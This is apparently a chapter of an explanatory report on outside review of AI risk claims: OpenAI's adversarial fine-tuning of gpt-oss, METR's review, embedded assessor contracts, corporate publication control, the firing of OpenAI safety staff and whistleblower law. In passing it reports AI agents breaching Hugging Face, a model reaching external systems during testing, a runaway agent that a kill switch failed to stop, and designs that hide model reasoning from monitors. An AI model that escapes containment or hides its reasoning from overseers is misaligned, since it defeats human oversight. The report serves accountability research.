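Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI therefore took the role of an attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, specialised data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it hardly ever refused. Then they trained one version further on biology, with web search, and another on hacking exercises.

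OpenAI defines High capability in biology as giving novices enough help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create a known biological threat. The researchers tested for this indirectly, with tasks such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They compared the model with human experts and with o3, a model OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the others. On professional-level hacking exercises, the hacking version scored three points below o3, and no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks.

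OpenAI's conclusion follows if gpt-oss is no more capable than o3 and o3 is below the High threshold. The evidence for the first condition is fairly good, although tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, put the biology version of gpt-oss roughly level with o3 on average. The second condition depends on where OpenAI set the threshold. o3 must have been close to it, because the company had recently begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

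OpenAI also claimed that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss. Two Chinese open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the work but after SecureBio had finished its tests, so OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them itself. The comparison was cautious because the researchers gave gpt-oss extra training and the other models none.

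### What the reviewers saw and changed

The reviewers were SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and methods, and had an hour to question the paper's authors. METR (2025) reported that the draft's preliminary results and the test transcripts METR read came from o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. The reviewers were therefore involved early enough to influence the gpt-oss experiments, and METR later checked the changes against the published paper.

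OpenAI also decided what the reviewers could recommend. Each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, be about elicitation or additional tests, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI also did not ask about better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the result.

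The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked urgent. METR alone made 17, 6 of them urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented 5 of its 7 recommendations on elicitation but only 2 of its 6 for additional tests.

The changes were substantial. OpenAI added training examples of faulty laboratory procedures, so that the model practised something closer to the test. It separated refusals from real failures, because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is. It also showed how scores changed when the model got more attempts. The reviewers pushed for these changes, which made a falsely low score less likely, even though a low score would have suited OpenAI. OpenAI also reran every model on a fixed version of ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, because an earlier version had overstated performance.

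OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations, none of which were among METR's six. One was to let the model make several attempts on every test and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little gain from doing so on the rest. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that no other test gave the same information. The third was to estimate what an attacker could do by using closed models and switching to gpt-oss when they refused. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the test questions, which were mostly harmless, so the result would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

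### The threshold METR could not check

METR's main unresolved question was what counts as High. The o3 model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. If a model has to beat all four baselines, o3 was below High only because of ProtocolQA. If three are enough, o3 should already have counted as High, and the comparison with o3 would be no reassurance about gpt-oss.

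METR asked for the criteria and the reasons behind them. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning or the procedure for registering them. Fixing thresholds in advance is supposed to stop researchers from changing them once they know the results, but outsiders who can't see the original thresholds can't check whether the company changed them.

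OpenAI wrote in the model card that it had "clarified the preparedness criteria" and listed this item as implemented, but METR classified it as partially addressed. This seems to be why OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight.

METR's account appeared on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the release. A confidentiality agreement required METR to submit it to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked for one material cut, to a passage on the criteria for High that described differences between the draft paper and the published version, because it considers its drafts confidential. METR said that its conclusions had not changed. Readers therefore know that OpenAI changed something in the paper relevant to the criteria, but not what it was.

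### Who decides inside OpenAI

Wallace and colleagues wrote that their paper did not aim to make the final judgment on risk. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from across OpenAI, made that judgment after reviewing the tests, and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High.

METR's recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group, which itself only advises. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, the group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. When the committee became independent of management in 2024, it gained the power to delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns, as Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reported.

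These rules may soon change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework after an unreleased model reached external systems during a hacking test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes risk reports arguing that its models are safe enough, and it has published reviews of them by its own staff and by outsiders. For a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model might secretly work against its developer, METR read the unredacted report, interviewed key employees, and read a draft of the internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Reading an internal review helps outsiders see where the company's own experts have doubts. METR did not list an internal review among the materials OpenAI initially shared for gpt-oss.

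METR also tried to mark each conclusion that depended on evidence the public could not see. This became much more important in November 2026, when it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR used internal data and staff interviews to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

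Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this at the top of its report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much of the conclusion they are taking on trust. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. That is a reasonable argument, but only people who have seen the redacted passages can judge whether all the redactions were necessary.

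### Outsiders who run their own tests

The gpt-oss reviewers mostly commented on experiments that OpenAI designed and ran. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the big AI companies have the equipment and expertise to repeat the large-scale training involved. For released models and tests that need less computing, an evaluator can produce its own evidence and publish it under its own name.

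On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The institute also disclosed conditions that made the task easier: the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. It concluded that the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking.

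Like ARC Prize with its hidden games, the institute controls both the test and how the result is described. This gives it more influence over the public record than METR had in 2025. But in this case the evaluator and the developer agreed that the models were dangerous. A company would find it harder to accept a report that its "below High" rating was wrong, particularly just before a launch.

### What gives a reviewer influence

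Access matters most, because reviewers can't question evidence they don't know about. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for outside audits. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels don't exist yet. The paper also recommends that auditors choose their own measures and criteria. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI defined which recommendations reviewers could make and kept the criteria for High to itself.

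A reviewer with good access can still run out of time. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. They initially had two days on site, and return visits brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

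Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything from their work. Until a model is public, even its answers to an assessor count as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under these terms, an assessor who wants to dispute one of OpenAI's claims on launch day needs OpenAI's consent.

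OpenAI offers to pay all of its assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. This addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but even an unpaid reviewer may want to be invited back. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do such assessments. They stand to gain from more auditing, but they also know the contracts better than most people do.

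Finally, a developer may not have to answer outside reviewers. OpenAI gave METR a reason for rejecting each of the METR recommendations it turned down, but the model card gives reasons for only three of the 11 recommendations that OpenAI did not adopt. When METR asked about the thresholds, a vague answer ended the discussion because METR could not delay the release or escalate the question.

### Credibility without control

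A critic could argue that reviews like this one lend a company credibility while leaving it in full control. The gpt-oss documents give this some support. OpenAI wrote in the model card that it had engaged experts to "independently review and validate" its method. A hurried reader might conclude that the experts had found the model safe to release, which METR had expressly not assessed. In November 2025, four weeks after METR published its remaining concern about the thresholds, OpenAI wrote that the reviewers had highlighted "decision-relevant gaps which were addressed". People had also been downloading the models for eleven weeks before METR could publish anything.

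However, the reviewers did improve the evidence. Without them, OpenAI would probably have trained the model on less suitable data and reported less about its refusals, and outsiders would have had trouble noticing. METR also stated publicly that OpenAI had not disclosed its criteria. That gives readers reason to trust the "below High" claim a little less, which suggests the review was not just for show.

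Of the four parts of a claim, the reviewers influenced the number and the test conditions, while OpenAI kept control of the interpretation. The critic is therefore right about the final decision but underrates the changes to the experiments. A short statement by the reviewers in the model card would have helped readers by showing them the open question on the day of the release.

### The promises of 2026

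Outside assessment became a much bigger issue after the Hugging Face breach. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment of its models and practices, and Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Both companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI then announced that outsiders would assess its safety cases, safeguards and dangerous capabilities, and investigate serious incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*.

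In difficult negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic later became more flexible. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff got company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

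OpenAI named four assessors a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. The table compares four of the arrangements at the two companies, using Reuters' account of Anthropic's terms, Apollo's published terms and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

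| Reviewer | Developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment staff, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of one chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
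| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts, for six weeks | Own report; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Anthropic listed freedom to publish without prior restrictions among the things an evaluator needs. SecureBio doesn't have that freedom yet, though Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

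Critics of OpenAI's programme said these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

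The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed went further, arguing that the structure made it easy for the company to hide things. The assessors' independence is also a concern. Mowshowitz relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team.

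Most of these promises were still untested in early December 2026. METR's report on Anthropic's research speed came from an earlier project, as McCandlish pointed out, and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI were only due to begin that month. Transluce did negotiate two terms that METR lacked in the gpt-oss review. It will publish which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it can take disputes directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

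## Company control over what Google and OpenAI researchers say

Transluce negotiated its publication terms before it started work at OpenAI, which employees can rarely do. Publication review gives managers, lawyers and communications staff a say in how researchers describe the company's models. Researchers can speak without approval, or resign and then speak, but both have serious drawbacks.

### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

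The best-documented dispute over publication review began at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led a 12-person AI ethics team there, had written a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others, later published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper argued that a language model strings together likely sequences of words without understanding them, and that people read meaning into the text because it is fluent. It also warned about the energy large models consume and the prejudices they absorb from text on the web. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

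Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru wrote that she would arrange to leave unless Google told her who had objected and what they had said. She says that Google then fired her, while Google says that it accepted and sped up her resignation, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a reprint of a Reuters investigation. Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google, said that the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them, and that reviewers had received it a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. The paper came out in March 2021 with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". By then Google had fired Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential documents out of the company.

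Reuters also uncovered a broader policy, which employees said began in June 2020. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before working on any of dozens of "sensitive topics". Careless studies of some topics, such as sorting faces by race or gender, could hurt people. Other topics were commercially or politically awkward, including the oil industry, China, content recommendation systems, and bias in Google's own services. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

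The investigation described changes to three other papers. The first was about recommendation systems like YouTube's. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. A draft had raised concerns that these systems can spread disinformation and contribute to political polarisation. In the published version, the authors wrote that the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and they removed every reference to Google's products. In the second paper, the authors toned down a remark about Google Translate's mistakes at company reviewers' request. In the third, researchers showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. They exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers and cut a discussion of the legal risks, but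 Google let them publish the finding.

The edits varied widely in severity. The third paper kept its main result, while the first gave readers nearly the opposite of the draft's warning. The Translate edit was the smallest, but it is the most relevant to capability claims because it made a product look slightly more accurate than the researchers had found.

Google declined to comment on the investigation. Dean had said earlier that month that the company supports research on AI ethics and had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year. He also said that Google was improving its review process, because too many checks can become cumbersome. Google clearly wasn't suppressing the whole subject, but Mitchell told Reuters that a company has "a serious problem of censorship" if it blocks qualified researchers for reasons that a good peer reviewer would not accept.

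### DeepMind's six-month embargo

Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind in 2023, and the combined lab increasingly focused on Gemini models. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that it had become harder to publish there. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarised the report, which said that researchers now needed several approvals and that strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months.

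The main purpose was to stop competitors from benefiting from Google's research. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to the newspaper's sources, DeepMind had also held back work that showed weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind worried that publishing the work on OpenAI's models would seem hostile, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. If these accounts are right, DeepMind's researchers could not correct an overstatement about Gemini or ChatGPT, although few people were better equipped to do so.

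DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Outsiders can't easily check how much the rules changed, because they can't count the papers a company holds back.

The rules may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. One researcher told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing is "a career killer". Nolan reported figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical workers. They show that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the spring of 2023, but only about two in the summer of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules contributed to the decline, but current and former staff mostly blamed better pay elsewhere, low morale and the chance to get stock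 in companies about to go public. About 60% of the people who left in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so freedom to publish can hardly have been the main attraction for most of them.

### OpenAI's economists

Complaints about publication at OpenAI go back at least to 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who had left that April, described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI. He blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff over what was appropriate to publish, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*.

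Miles Brundage, who later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI that October. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave "more freedom to publish" as one of his reasons. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and accepted that a company needs some limits, but had come to find OpenAI's too restrictive. His complaint is more persuasive because he was fairly sympathetic to the company's position.

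The economist Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which summarised a Wired report. At least one other member of the team also left. Landymore reported in *Closed Book* that four people told Wired that frustration over publishing led to the departures, and that OpenAI had become more guarded about research suggesting that AI could harm the economy.

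OpenAI told Wired that its economists do rigorous work on both the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. Kwon argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it also has to work on solutions. This would be a good reason to publish a remedy alongside a worrying result, but it doesn't justify withholding the result until there is one.

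The evidence against OpenAI is weaker than the evidence against Google in 2020. In Google's case, Reuters had seen drafts and correspondence, so readers could compare what the researchers first wrote with what they published. The public accounts of OpenAI's economic research rest on one farewell message and unnamed sources. They are still relevant because claims about jobs are partly claims about what models can do. A developer that advertises a model as able to do an analyst's work also implies that analysts' jobs may be at risk, and it may want its economists to emphasize productivity gains instead.

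### From draft to publication

Publication review differs between companies, but an invented case can show how the steps fit together. Suppose a researcher at Larkspur, the company from the LeaseBench example, tests whether Larkspur 3 detects when a lease lacks a clause it should have. The model misses 70% of the missing clauses. The researcher writes a paper about this result, which would embarrass Larkspur because it said in its launch post that the model "reviews contracts like an experienced lawyer".

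Larkspur checks every paper for trade secrets. This paper also needs a second review because it concerns one of Larkspur's own products. A lawyer, a policy specialist, a communications manager and a research director must all approve it. Any of the four can delay the paper, although only the director has the training to judge the experiment.

The communications manager asks the researcher to write "a commercial language model" instead of "Larkspur 3". The lawyer wants to cut a paragraph on who is liable for a missed clause. The director approves the paper but delays it for six months because it describes how the team built its test, and Larkspur is selling Larkspur 4 by the time the paper is published.

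Every sentence in the published paper is true, and other scientists can still learn from it that language models are bad at noticing gaps in contracts. But a law firm choosing software can't tell that the paper contradicts Larkspur's launch post, and Larkspur can tell anyone who guesses this that the model is out of date.

Researchers have poor options for appealing a company's objection to a paper. Reuters' account of Google's review mentions no formal route, and Gebru's attempt to find out who had objected ended with her departure. A researcher can argue with a manager or appeal to a more senior one. Having coauthors at a university helps a good deal, because the company can't order them to withdraw a paper. Gebru's coauthor Bender, at the University of Washington, did not need Google's permission to publish.

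### Secrecy, hazard and reputation

Companies have some good reasons to review papers. A research group may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training technique that a competitor could copy for nothing. Some results are dangerous to publish, such as a working method for removing a model's safeguards. In 2019, OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages over nine months because it feared that people would use the full version to produce disinformation, and it explained this publicly at the time.

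Protecting the company's reputation is a much worse reason to change a paper than protecting trade secrets or preventing misuse, at least for the reader. One way to recognise it is to ask whether the company would still want the change if the results had been the opposite. Competitors could copy a training method, and people could misuse a recipe for removing safeguards, whether or not the paper makes the model look good. But nobody at Google would have asked for a softer sentence about Google Translate if the researchers had praised its translations. DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish weak results for Gemini also depends on the results being weak, unless those papers also contained something secret.

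A company's reasons for objecting to a paper overlap. The paper on extracting training data described an attack on language models, exposed a legal problem and made the industry look careless. A reviewer who mainly wants to avoid embarrassment can cite security instead, and neither the author nor the public can easily tell. Reviewers would find this harder if companies had to give authors their reasons in writing.

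The length of a publication delay can also indicate the reason for it. Six months may be enough to protect a commercial lead in a fast-moving field. It does little about a hazard that will still exist six months later, but it can spare a company embarrassment if a model with bad results is out of date by the time they are published.

### David Robinson's essay

Robinson's October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", is mainly about how the company handles danger. Robinson wrote, in a passage Mint quoted, that OpenAI's safety approach "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". OpenAI releases systems, learns what goes wrong and fixes it, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this guarantees some failures, and that failures are becoming too dangerous to learn from.

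*Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, in Tom's Hardware, lists as examples the Hugging Face breach and a later incident in which an AI "kill switch" failed to stop a runaway agent. Robinson compared AI labs with the nuclear industry, which builds in backups so that one broken part or one human mistake doesn't cause a disaster. The essay called for AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. It also called for new science to ensure that models make safe choices when people aren't watching, before anyone builds much more capable systems.

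Neither Mint nor Tom's Hardware reported any allegation that the safety reports Robinson oversaw were inaccurate, or that OpenAI's management changed their findings. A safety report can describe a test correctly even if the company should have run more tests or delayed the launch. The reported parts of the essay therefore give readers reason to worry about how carefully OpenAI releases its models, but no specific reason to distrust any number in a system card.

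Robinson also wrote that it might have been better to stay and fight for a change in thinking, but that the speed of work at OpenAI made this nearly impossible. Robinson directly controlled the safety reports but apparently did not see them as a way to slow the company down.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees at about the time Robinson left: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and programme manager Jasmine Wang. The dispute is partly about who may tell outsiders how well anyone can monitor OpenAI's models.

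Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought gives researchers one of their best ways to catch a misbehaving model, and Balesni and Korbak co-led a widely supported 2025 paper on preserving it. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and wrote a similar one, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. Balesni says OpenAI gave him permission to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

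Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach and had argued inside the company that METR was not getting enough access. Greenblatt also worked on the investigation.

On 1 September, two days before OpenAI launched Astra, the news site The Information reported that a new technique made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". OpenAI then investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

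The three fired researchers published a letter on 8 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the letter and their separate posts. OpenAI answered on 9 October in a statement reprinted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). The table gives both accounts, including what each side told the Wall Street Journal and NPR.

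| Question | The three employees | OpenAI | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | Korbak heard that it was how he communicated with METR; Balesni, that he spoke too much to outside safety groups; Wang, that she had accessed an executive's email | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once, and not only in dealing with an outside evaluator | Which policies, and what each person did |
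| Did they leak secrets? | They never shared confidential information outside the company and were not The Information's source | They "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" | What the information was, and whether anyone outside received it |
| Did the Signal chats matter? | OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages, which are a normal security precaution | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason | What the deleted messages said |
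| What about the executive's email? | OpenAI gave Wang access for recruiting; she asked IT to remove it, later opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem | What, in that case, the problem was |
| Was it punishment for raising concerns? | They believe the stated reasons were a pretext | No; the company has never fired anyone for raising concerns | Any internal record of how OpenAI made the decision |

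Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to The Information. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report.

Neither account is complete. OpenAI said there was "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, but did not say what it was. Companies often have legal reasons to keep personnel matters private, and the employees naturally described their own conduct in the best light. However, all three say they never received a written explanation, which OpenAI could have given them privately. The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI had good grounds.

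The three also disagree with OpenAI about what the rules were. According to Financial Express, they wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along. Korbak believed he was following company norms when he talked to the evaluators. If the rules were unclear, a researcher could have broken one in good faith. The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, which seems sensible whichever side is right about the dismissals.

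OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its promise to bring in outside assessors. Mowshowitz pointed out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. The employees had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was among the assessors OpenAI named in November.

The effect on colleagues may last longer. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Even with a good contract, an outside reviewer needs employees to explain which tests went badly and where to look. If employees think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly, the reviewer will learn less, and readers of the report won't know what is missing.

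Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They asked for answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

### What protects an employee who objects

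Former OpenAI employees can criticise the company more freely than they could a few years ago. Until 2024, departing staff had to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company (a non-disparagement agreement) or risk losing equity they had already earned. One departing employee, Kokotajlo, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). It dropped the clause and released most former employees from it. Staff must still keep the company's secrets after they leave, so a former researcher can say that a launch post exaggerates what a model can do, but may not be free to publish the internal test results that show this.

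Current employees can report a problem internally, but managers don't have to agree with them. OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline in March 2024. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cited The New York Times. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to ship the models on time.

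California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the biggest AI developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell directors about reports every quarter. Developers may not punish employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if those employees report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" roughly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. An employee who challenges a punishment must show that the report contributed to it. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway.

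This change in the burden of proof is useful because motives are hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right, and an employee suing under ordinary rules might struggle to prove retaliation.

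SB 53 covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not cover reports to METR or a newspaper. Balesni's and Korbak's warnings to their own managers might qualify if they concerned a serious enough danger, but their conversations with METR and Greenblatt probably would not. It is also unclear whether a programme manager like Wang is among the employees the law protects.

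SB 53 would normally not cover an exaggerated product claim. If Larkspur overstates how well its model reviews contracts, customers may lose money, but nobody faces a catastrophe. However, SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which can include claims that understate a dangerous ability. An employee with reasonable grounds to believe that a "below High" rating is false could therefore be protected when reporting it to the attorney general.

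California's general whistleblower law covers more kinds of claim. It protects employees who report a suspected violation of any state or federal law to the authorities or to a superior. This would include reports about a product claim that an employee reasonably believes to be illegal advertising, but not about one that is merely unfair. The comparison "99.9% against 7.8%" can mislead people even if both numbers are correct, but the law would protect an employee who complained about it only if they had reasonable grounds to think it was illegal.

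European Union law is broader still, at least for people who work in Europe. The 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including consumer protection and its ban on misleading commercial practices. Since August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act. It can also protect employees who go public, for example if the authorities did not respond adequately to an earlier report or if the public is in imminent danger. An employer that punishes a whistleblower has to prove that it had another reason. A researcher could rely on these rules when challenging a false claim aimed at consumers, but they are less likely to help a researcher in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

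The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would extend protection nationwide to current and former employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it quickly in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Like SB 53, the bill is mainly about danger, so a researcher who objects to an inflated benchmark score would usually still have to persuade the people who wrote the launch post.

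## Llama 4 and the rules of a public leaderboard

Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model on 5 April 2025 with open weights, so outside researchers could check the company's claims without a contract or permission. Within days, they noticed that a prominent score in the launch post was for a different version of the model. The score came from LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), which ran the most closely watched ranking of chatbots at the time. On the site, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

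### Second place and 32nd place

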